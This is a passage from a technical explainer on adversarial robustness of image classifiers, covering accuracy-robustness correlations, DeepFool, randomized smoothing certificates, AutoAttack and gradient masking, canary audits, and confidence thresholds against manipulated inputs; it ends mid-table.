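| Ordinary | 0.891 | 0.322 |
| Adversarial | 0.989 | 0.985 |

With ordinary training, clean accuracy looks like an excellent guide to robustness when the attack is weak. An attack with a budget of zero would leave the images unchanged and give a correlation of exactly 1, and weaker attacks are likely to give correlations closer to that. Anyone who reports that accuracy predicts robustness should therefore show that the attack was strong.

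The 0.322 correlation is also hard to interpret, because a strong attack at this budget defeats ordinary networks on most images. The correlation therefore partly reflects how models rank when nearly all of them fail. Jung and colleagues also used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Networks found by an automated search for the most accurate architecture averaged 94.65% clean accuracy but only 18.74% under APGD at a budget of 1/255, and their accuracy would be even lower at 8/255.

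With adversarial training, clean and robust accuracy are almost perfectly correlated. Wu and colleagues found that an architecture's clean accuracy after ordinary training predicts its accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, with a correlation of 0.970. Its accuracy under PGD after ordinary training is a far worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.382. Someone choosing an architecture to train adversarially would therefore do better to start with those that are most accurate on clean images after ordinary training than with those that best resist attack.

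These correlations are high partly because the collection includes many poor architectures, which do badly on every measure. Wu and colleagues report that the two rankings agree less well among the best architectures, which are the ones people choose between. Even so, choosing by clean accuracy sacrificed very little accuracy under PGD. After adversarial training, the best architecture kept 48.2% accuracy under PGD. One search method found architectures that averaged 47.8% when it selected for clean accuracy alone, and 48.1% when it selected for accuracy under PGD.

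The same kind of search on the ordinary networks was much less successful. Searching for accuracy under a weak FGSM attack instead of clean accuracy lowered clean accuracy from 94.65% to 93.86% and raised accuracy under APGD from 18.74% to 23.18%. The highest APGD accuracy in the collection was 54.02%, but that network may have had much lower clean accuracy, so the searches did not necessarily miss a model that was good at both. Robustness also varied a great deal for reasons other than size, with average accuracy across the attacks ranging from 21% to 40% among 408 architectures with the same number of parameters.

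### A line through six models

An earlier comparison had suggested that accuracy actively harms robustness. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet models with clean accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. For each image that a model classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would make it give a randomly chosen wrong label. They found that this change shrank in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate. For the L∞ measure, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the fitted line was

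change = 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062.

Each halving of the error rate lowers the change needed to fool a model by 0.02. On this trend, AlexNet, with 43.1% error, should take a change of about 0.038 to fool, and NASNet, with 17.3% error, about 0.011. Su and colleagues concluded that developers who pursue accuracy alone sacrifice robustness.

The line is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was fitted to only six of the 18 models. These six formed the Pareto frontier, which means that none of the 18 was both more accurate and harder to fool than any of them. On any such frontier, a more accurate model has to be easier to fool, because otherwise it would beat the less accurate model on both measures and the less accurate one would not be on the frontier. So selecting the models this way guaranteed a downward slope, whatever the relation across all 18.

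In Su and colleagues' comparison of image networks, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness was inconsistent. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network, had the third-lowest accuracy, at 59.1%, yet was among the easiest to fool. Within several families of networks, deeper versions were generally more accurate and slightly harder to fool by the L∞ measure. Su and colleagues found that a network's family mattered more than its size. Their comparison supports the modest claim that the most accurate networks of the time were not the most robust.

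### What robust training costs in accuracy

The results for those 18 models don't show how much accuracy a developer gives up by training for robustness. Papers on robust models usually don't show this either, because they compare a new robust model with earlier robust models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes the missing comparison for 186 models on RobustBench by subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each robust one. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a set of small pictures like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

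| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
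| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Robust training lowers clean accuracy by less than the gap to the best ordinary model suggests, because that model often has a more advanced architecture and may have been trained on more data. Comparing models with the same architecture removes much of this difference, and the robust models are still 4 to 14 points less accurate.

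Even the matched gaps are approximate. Bunzel found an ordinary counterpart for 184 of the robust models, but 94 of these counterparts are proxies, meaning related architectures with published accuracy. For example, a WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the larger WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-100, leaving out the proxies shrinks the gap by three and a half points but leaves only ten models. The ordinary accuracies also come from papers and model collections that used different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest group had extra training data, which may hide some of the accuracy loss. The tables are more reliable than some of the figure captions. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model in that group at or below 64% clean accuracy, which can't be right if their average is 87.49%.

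Two robust models had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, so robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. Robust ImageNet models have also become more accurate, from an average of 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, the latest in the comparison. Over the same years, the best ordinary model went from 87.54% to 91.00%. The gap between the robust average and the best ordinary model roughly halved, but it was still more than 13 points.

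### Why the most accurate model is usually a fragile one

A company that deploys the ImageNet model with the highest clean accuracy will almost always get an ordinary model rather than a robust one. In Bunzel's comparison, the ordinary counterparts of the robust models had a median accuracy of 83.12%, about ten points above the robust models' average. The sampling error on the usual 50,000 test images is about 0.3 points, far smaller than that gap. The accuracy ranking doesn't show that an attacker could defeat the ordinary model on nearly every image.

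Among robust models, the more accurate ones tend to be more robust, but this pattern can reverse when ordinary models are included. Reznik and colleagues list 17 robust models with clean accuracies from 69.6% to 79.6%. If some ordinary models with 80% to 85% clean accuracy and almost no accuracy under attack are added, the most accurate models in the combined list are the least robust. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Clean accuracy can help someone choose between models that had the same robust training, but it misleads anyone who doesn't know how the models were trained.

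A ranking by accuracy would favor ordinary models even if robust training reduced accuracy only because current methods are poor or the datasets are too small. The theoretical trade-offs described earlier are therefore not needed to explain this.

### Accuracy on the line

Clean accuracy is a much better guide when the inputs change without an attacker. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models on ordinary test images and on images from a different source. For many such changes, a model's accuracy on the new images was a nearly linear function of its accuracy on the ordinary ones, after suitable rescaling of both. Exceptions included some artificial corruptions and a set of medical images, and later work has found more.

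Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, found a similar pattern among 706 robust models. They tested these on other photographs of the same classes and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise. Under many of these shifts, accuracy before the change predicted accuracy after it along a straight line. Two of their CIFAR-10 models show how differently an attack behaves:

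| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 89.6% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| DDPM | 88.7% | 70.6% | 66.2% |

RST's lead of 0.9 points survived the change of images intact. Under attack it became a deficit of 6.4 points.

Test accuracy did not predict accuracy on corrupted images among the ResNet-50 copies, but those copies differed by only about a tenth of a point in test accuracy, while the models in the other comparisons differed by many points. D'Amour and colleagues' results also fit the broader pattern, since BiT was ten points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and did better on every stress test. A large lead in accuracy usually carries over to new photographs, but a very small one may not. In a set of 13 models discussed later, clean accuracy predicted their ranking on corrupted images almost perfectly. The relation can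 be weaker for single types of corruption. Jung and colleagues found that the ranking of their architectures on one type did little to predict their ranking on another.

A simple model may explain why the line appears. Suppose each photograph's difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier with skill s correctly classifies every photograph whose difficulty is below s. Its accuracy is Φ(s), or Φ(s − 0.5) on new photographs that are harder by 0.5 on average. A classifier with 90% accuracy has a skill of 1.28 and scores 78% on the new photographs, while one with 95% has a skill of 1.64 and scores 87%. Both accuracies depend only on s, so the classifier that is more accurate on the original photographs is also more accurate on the new ones. The model assumes that photographs hard for one classifier are also hard for the others, which is plausible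 when nobody selected them with a particular classifier in mind.

An attacker does target a particular classifier, and exploits how quickly its margin can fall as the input changes, which s does not measure. Suppose two models classify a photograph correctly with the same logit margin of 2. In the first, the worst possible change reduces the margin by 100 for each unit of L∞ distance, and in the second by 1,000. The first model's answer stays the same under any change smaller than 0.02, while a change just over 0.002 can flip the second's. An attacker with a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, can therefore defeat the second model but not the first.

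D'Amour and colleagues analysed pairs of simple networks that differed only in their random weights and had the same average error. They then added the same small shift to every test input. When they chose the shift to harm one network, its error roughly tripled, but the other's hardly changed. A new camera might also shift every input in the same way, but this shift was an attack because they chose it using the weights of the network it harmed.

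A fixed collection of manipulated images is a poor test of robustness. Su and colleagues tried the images that fooled each of their 18 models on the other 17. Images made for a network in the VGG family often fooled other families too, but most of the other images fooled only networks in the family they were made for. A model could therefore do well on such a collection just because the images were made to fool a different model.

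Even robust accuracy predicts little about resistance to other kinds of attack. Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy on new photographs rose linearly with robust accuracy on the original test images when the attack stayed the same. But robust accuracy correlated poorly with resistance to attacks that recolour or warp an image instead of making small bounded changes to its pixels. The model with the highest robust accuracy in their main CIFAR-10 list scored 70.7% under the attack it was trained to resist and averaged 35.8% under six unfamiliar ones. Another model, with a robust accuracy of only 53.8%, averaged 46.2% under the same six.

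## Perturbation effort and how it is measured

Robust accuracy depends on the budget that someone chose for the test. Perturbation effort avoids that choice. For a single input, it is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's decision. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x),

where k(x) is the class that the model assigns to input x, r is the change, and ‖r‖ is its size by L2 or another measure. The definition compares the new decision with the old one, so even an input that the model gets wrong has an effort. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose effort is greater than ε.

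### The distance to a flat boundary

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the effort exactly. Suppose the classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. To change the class, an attacker has to move the score just past zero. A step of L2 length t changes the score most when it is parallel to the weights w, and the change is then t‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. The L2 effort is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. If the attacker can instead move every pixel by up to t, the best attack moves each one by the full t in whichever direction moves the score toward zero. That changes the score by t times the sum of the absolute weights, so the L∞ effort is |f(x)|/Σ|wᵢ|.

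Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.8 and 0.1, and a classifier has weights 3 and −4 and bias b = 0. The image's score is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.

| Measure | Calculation | Effort | Change to the two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2 / √(3² + 4²) | 0.40 | −0.24, +0.32 |
| L∞ | 2 / (3 + 4) | 0.29 | −0.29, +0.29 |
| L0 | one pixel is enough | 1 | 0, +0.50 |

Doubling both weights would double the score to 4, but the score would also fall twice as fast, so every effort in the table would stay the same. A score or a logit margin therefore does not measure distance.

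The same formulas apply to the classifier that averaged 10,000 weak features. Each weight is 1/10,000, so the absolute weights add up to 1, and a typical score of 0.03 gives an L∞ effort of 0.03. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 has twice what a typical input requires.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary, and the effort is the distance to the nearest one. That boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. The earlier image had logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "fox" and 0 for "truck". If the gap between "cat" and "fox" can shrink by 4 per unit of distance, the "fox" boundary is 0.5 away. If the gap between "cat" and "truck" can shrink by 20 per unit, the "truck" boundary is only 0.25 away, although the probability of "truck" is under 1%.

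### DeepFool

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so no such formula gives their effort. DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear near the current point, takes the step that would fool the linear version, and checks whether the real network has changed its answer:

1. For each rival class, compute the gap between the original class's logit and the rival's, and the gradient of that gap.
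2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient to estimate the distance to that rival's boundary.
3. Step straight towards the nearest estimated boundary, by the estimated distance.
4. If the network still gives the original class, repeat from the new point.

The algorithm also enlarges the total change by 2%, because the steps may approach the boundary without crossing it. For example, suppose the score is x² − 1 and the input starts at x = 2. The boundary is at x = 1, so the true effort is 1. The first three steps have lengths 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, which bring x to 1.0003, and the extra 2% moves it past the boundary. On image networks, the algorithm usually needed fewer than three steps.

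DeepFool doesn't always find the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. If the score is 4 − x² and the search starts at x = 1, the nearest boundary point is x = 2, so the true effort is 1. But the first step has length 1.5 and lands at x = 2.5. The algorithm stops there because it has crossed the boundary, and it returns an answer 50% too large.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM, a single-step attack. The table gives the average perturbation size as a fraction of the image's L2 norm.

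| Dataset and network | Clean error | Effort by DeepFool | Effort by FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 |

The single-step figures are 3.5 to 25 times larger than DeepFool's, partly because the researchers used one step size for all images and made it large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. On ImageNet, the weaker single-step method makes GoogLeNet look harder to fool than CaffeNet, but DeepFool needs smaller changes to fool GoogLeNet than to fool CaffeNet. By DeepFool's measure, the more accurate network is easier to fool in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pairs but harder to fool in the MNIST pair.

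### Searching with the model's decisions alone

DeepFool needs the network's gradients. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the predicted class can still estimate the effort by starting from any input that the network classifies differently. In the two-pixel example, an attacker could start from an image with pixels 0 and 0.1, which scores −0.4. Repeatedly halving the interval between this image and the original, and keeping the half that contains the boundary, leads to a first pixel of 0.133, a distance of 0.667 from the original. Ten tests locate the boundary to within 0.001.

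The attacker then looks for a closer point along the boundary. Raising the second pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 still gives the wrong answer, and another midpoint search towards the original ends at a distance of 0.56. Repeating this, and keeping only the moves that shorten the distance, brings the attacker towards the true minimum of 0.40. With thousands of pixels, most sideways moves don't shorten the distance, so the search can take a great many queries. But hiding or corrupting the model's gradients doesn't stop the search, because it doesn't use them.

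### Attacks and certificates

A successful attack gives an upper bound on effort, because the smallest change that alters the decision can be no larger than the one the attack made. Failed attacks can't establish a lower bound, since they may have missed a smaller change that works. A lower bound has to come from a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the decision.

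The simplest certificate divides the logit margin by a limit on how fast that margin can fall as the input changes. A good limit is hard to find. If each of ten layers can double the size of a change, multiplying across layers gives a limit of 1,024, even if no actual change is doubled by all ten. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that such global bounds tend to be very loose for expressive networks. At the time, nobody had made exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal activations.

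Cohen and colleagues avoided analysing the network by building a new classifier from it. Their smoothed classifier adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability at least p, which must be above one half, no change with an L2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

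can alter the smoothed classifier's decision. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network answers "cat" on 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. Allowing for sampling error, p is at least 98.9% with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57.

The proof uses the worst network that could have produced those counts. For any change, that network has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, and a change of length t lowers the probability of "cat" to Φ(2.29 − t/σ). The probability is still 86% at t = 0.3 and falls to 50% at t = 0.57. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error. Here the formula gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, but not for the network inside it.

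Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs, taking about 110 seconds for each. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large.

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 would let an attacker change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 3% of the range each. Certifying larger radii takes more noise, which lowers clean accuracy. Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the formula certifies only about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that never changes its answer. The certificate covers the classifier's decision but doesn't guarantee that it will make one. The practical version of the classifier abstains when the vote is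 close, and an attacker can force this with a change slightly smaller than R.

An attack and a certificate together can place a model's robust accuracy within a narrow range. For one MNIST network, the developers had proved that robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 was at least 93.32%. A later set of attacks reduced measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. The network's original paper had reported 96.38% under a weaker attack.

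### Masked gradients and AutoAttack

That second set of attacks was AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because many published defences had turned out to be much weaker than reported. Most of those defences had been tested with PGD, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the model's loss and, whenever the input leaves the perturbation budget, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the usual loss function.

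The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the right class. Its gradient is a sum in which every term is multiplied by 1 − p or by the probability of a wrong class. When the model is almost certain of the right class, these factors are close to zero. Multiplying the logits 5, 3 and 0 by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it lowers the probability of "fox" to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attack no longer finds the boundary, even though the boundary has not moved and the true effort is the same.

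One CIFAR-10 network had 81.3% clean accuracy and 79.67% accuracy under an attack that used cross-entropy, but the full set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective, although this does not change the network's decisions.

Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. For a correctly classified input, the loss is minus the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give −2/5, and so do logits of 500, 300 and 0. APGD, their self-adjusting version of PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. At intervals, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss.

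AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if it survives all of them:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with the new loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses the model's scores but no gradients.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 published models, and for the remaining model the difference was 0.03 points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 or very close to it.

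| Network from | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry et al. | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| Pang et al. | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao et al. | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

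By the reported figures, Zhang and Xu's network was more than 20 points more robust than Madry's, a standard adversarially trained network, but under AutoAttack it is almost 8 points less robust. Every attack except APGD with the new loss did very badly on at least one model, so a tester who used only one of those attacks might have been badly misled.

Several checks can reveal a faulty test without a better attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, recommend looking for "hardness inversion", where a model seems to do better against a stronger attacker. An attacker who knows the whole model can always imitate one who doesn't, so the extra knowledge should never make an attack less successful. Xiao's network fails this check because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than all three gradient-based attacks.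 Testers can also count the gradient entries that are exactly zero, or divide the logits by a constant and attack again.

Another check is to raise the budget until the attack should succeed everywhere. With an L∞ budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing one class. If measured accuracy stays above that level, the attack is too weak. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on some datasets, FGSM failed to fool networks on some images even with very large steps.

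Running an attack for longer is a poor substitute for these checks. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps, so an attack run for 1,000 steps may be no stronger than one run for 50. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not a final one, so RobustBench lists a model's best known robust accuracy alongside its AutoAttack result. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method for assembling the set of attacks automatically.

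### From single inputs to a whole model

The effort needed to make a model misclassify an input varies between inputs. People can summarise these efforts with the average or the median, or plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, which gives what Biggio and Roli call a security evaluation curve. The curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. If inputs that are already misclassified count as having zero effort, the area under the whole curve equals the average effort.

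Which model is harder to fool can depend on which of these summaries is used. Suppose model A classifies nine of ten inputs correctly, and each of the nine has an effort of 0.02. Model B classifies eight correctly, of which four have an effort of 0.005 and four have an effort of 0.05.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy at a budget of 0.01 | 90% | 40% |
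| Accuracy at a budget of 0.03 | 0% | 40% |
| Median effort | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Area under the whole curve | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Area up to a budget of 0.03 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

The curves cross at 0.02 because A's inputs all take moderate effort to flip, while B's are either very easy or fairly hard to flip. A has the higher median effort and B has the higher average, but A also has the larger area under its curve if both curves stop at 0.03. A single number is a safe basis for choosing a model only if one curve stays above the other over all the budgets that matter.

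Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, used such curves to choose between eight spam filters. They trained two kinds of linear classifier on 10,000 emails, using 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features, and tested them on the next 10,000. They scored each filter by how much spam it caught, averaged over settings that blocked up to 10% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the eight filters did about equally well. The simulated spammer knew each filter's weights and could add or disguise a limited number of words per message. As that limit rose, the filters' scores fell at very different rates, and all reached zero between 30 and 50 words. A logistic regression filter with 20,000 words clearly did best at every limit.

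In the same paper, one version of a network intrusion detector did slightly better than another without an attack, but fell behind once attack traffic made up about 1% of the training data. The other version's performance hardly changed until that share passed 30%. This attack altered the training data instead of the inputs to a finished model, but the designer faces the same choice between giving up a little accuracy when there is no attack and risking a much larger loss under attack.

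### Looking for the easiest inputs

Averages and medians do not show which inputs are most vulnerable to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) proposed an audit that focuses on weak points. The auditor picks a few training images as canaries, gives them wrong labels and trains the model as usual. If the model has learned a canary's wrong label, the auditor looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the model return the true one.

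The auditor uses a reference model trained without canaries to choose images that seem close to a boundary. The wrong label is usually the class with the reference model's second-highest logit. Each image's score is its logit margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the images with the lowest scores become canaries. A negative score means the L∞ distance to a flat boundary, by the formula given earlier, is less than ε.

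On CIFAR-10, Jung and Szyller mislabelled 1% of the 50,000 training images and tested three forms of adversarial training at a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Success of ordinary attack | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

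With standard adversarial training, the model learned the wrong label for 337 of the 500 canaries, and the audit restored the true label for 307 of those. Half the budget was enough for 61% of them. Jung and Szyller conclude that ordinary tests miss systematic failures.

The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary attack pushes a correctly classified image towards a wrong class, while the audit pushes a mislabelled image towards the class it really belongs to. A network that has memorised "dog" for a picture of a cat may assign "dog" only to that picture and images very close to it, so a small change should be enough to restore "cat". One of the paper's comparisons supports this. With TRADES, the audit restored 54% of learned canaries even when it picked the images at random, compared with a success rate of 39% for the ordinary attack. Mislabelling alone may therefore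 explain more of the gap than the careful choice of images does. The method that learned the most wrong labels also had the fewest restored, perhaps because it had learned them more firmly, which makes the differences between training methods hard to interpret.

The audit of randomized smoothing allows a closer comparison because it reports certified L2 radii for both groups. The average radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, so the certificates held, but they covered much smaller perturbations for the canaries. An evaluator could also report the lowest 1% or 5% of perturbation efforts on the test set to describe the weakest ordinary inputs, which requires no retraining.

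### Attackers who don't need small changes

All of these measurements assume that the attacker starts from a given input and wants to change it as little as possible. Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers seldom face those constraints. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change, but found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over without knowing anything about machine learning.

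Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most photographs it is a large change by any of the usual distance measures. The average effort over a test set also overstates the effort needed by attackers who can choose their starting input. If 5% of possible inputs are easy to flip, someone who tries 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one.

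Biggio and Roli agree that it is a misconception that attacks must make minimal changes. They still use the smallest change that fools a model to measure how sensitive it is. For a security test, they would have the attacker use the whole budget of allowed change to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer, and repeat this over a range of budgets. This answers the complaint about minimal changes, but the tester still has to decide which changes a real attacker could make.

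Tests that use small changes can still show that a model is vulnerable. An attacker who may make any change may also make a small one, so a model that takes little effort to fool is vulnerable to freer attackers too. High effort is much weaker evidence of reliability, as Li and colleagues found when models that resisted small pixel changes did poorly against recolouring and warping. Gilmer and colleagues add that even a real weakness may not be worth fixing if an easier attack exists. They doubt that a stop-sign detector should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to resist faint changes, since the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Because robust training lowers clean accuracy, a developer should be able to name an attacker that the training would stop.

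### Other units of effort

Where distance means little, researchers count something closer to the attacker's actual effort. For the spam filters, they counted changed words. For tabular data, such as loan applications, they can count the fields an applicant has to alter. An attacker without access to the model also has to send queries, and measuring only distance leaves out that effort. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed to add only nine words to a message, but had to send more than 60,000 test messages to find them. Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries per image in AutoAttack.

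The number of steps an attack takes is a convenient measure of effort because any iterative attack records it. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tracked 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per model. Models with quite different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similarly steady gradients, but the number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the models better. However, the count depends on the tester's settings: each step was a quarter of the budget, and smaller steps would have produced higher counts for the same models.

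The natural unit of effort against a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint is the number of traits an impostor has to fake. Biggio and colleagues simulated one such system, set to accept 90% of genuine users and only one impostor in 1,000. They found that one good fake was often enough, although designers had commonly assumed that it would take two. An impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. These rates may be too high, because fakes are usually imperfect in practice.

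Effort also includes the time and skill an attack takes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if the features it relies on take criminals a lot of effort to change. Prompts have no natural distance between them, so testers of language models often count repeated attempts or the hours an expert needs to find a prompt that works.

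## Confidence thresholds and which manipulated inputs they stop

A developer who cannot make a model's decisions hard to change may still be able to keep people from acting on the wrong ones. The usual way is to reject answers in which the model has little confidence:

1. Run the model on clean, labelled inputs and record its confidence in each prediction.
2. Choose a threshold from those values, for example the highest one that keeps 99% of the correct predictions.
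3. In use, give the model's answer if its confidence reaches the threshold.
4. Pass every other input to a person.

Researchers call this selective prediction. The threshold in step 2 comes from clean inputs alone, but step 3 applies it to every input, including those an attacker has altered to get past it.

### The risk-coverage curve

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model still answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Plotting the two measures at every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

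Suppose a model makes ten predictions, eight of them correct. The table lists all ten from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the developer sets the threshold at that row's confidence.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 96% | right | 30% | 0% |
| 93% | right | 40% | 0% |
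| 90% | right | 50% | 0% |
| 85% | right | 60% | 0% |
| 78% | wrong | 70% | 14.3% |
| 70% | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 60% | wrong | 90% | 22.2% |
| 52% | right | 100% | 20% |

With a threshold of 80%, the model answers six inputs, all correctly, and a person handles the other four. The average of the last column, 6.9%, is the area under the curve. It depends on both the number of errors and where they fall in the ranking. AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is true of 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81.

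Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold can work very well on clean data. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a CIFAR-10 network with about 95% accuracy. Rejecting its least confident 20% of predictions cuts the error rate on the rest to about 0.5%.

### Calibration describes clean inputs

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 1,000 clean inputs a confidence of 90% and is right about 900 of them. If an attacker then submits 1,000 manipulated inputs, and the model gets each one wrong with 90% confidence, it is right on only 45% of all the inputs with that confidence. The original calibration measurement was correct but, like clean accuracy, applied only to clean inputs.

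Better calibration on clean data does not solve the problem of manipulated inputs passing a confidence threshold. A common calibration method divides all the logits by a constant, which in a two-class model changes the confidences but keeps their order. If the developer then adjusts the threshold to accept the same clean inputs as before, it will also accept the same manipulated inputs.

### Getting a wrong answer past the threshold

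A threshold makes the attacker's task harder because the wrong class has to win by a wide margin. With two classes, 99% confidence requires a logit gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. In the earlier example, the model classifies a photograph correctly with a logit margin of 2, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of about 0.016. The attacker has to lower the margin by 2 to change the answer, but by 6.6 to make the model 99% confident in the wrong answer. The table shows the distances required at three rates of fall in the margin.

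| Fall in margin per unit of distance | Distance to change the answer | Distance to 99% confidence in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.066 | The attack fails even without a threshold |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.033 | The threshold stops the attack |
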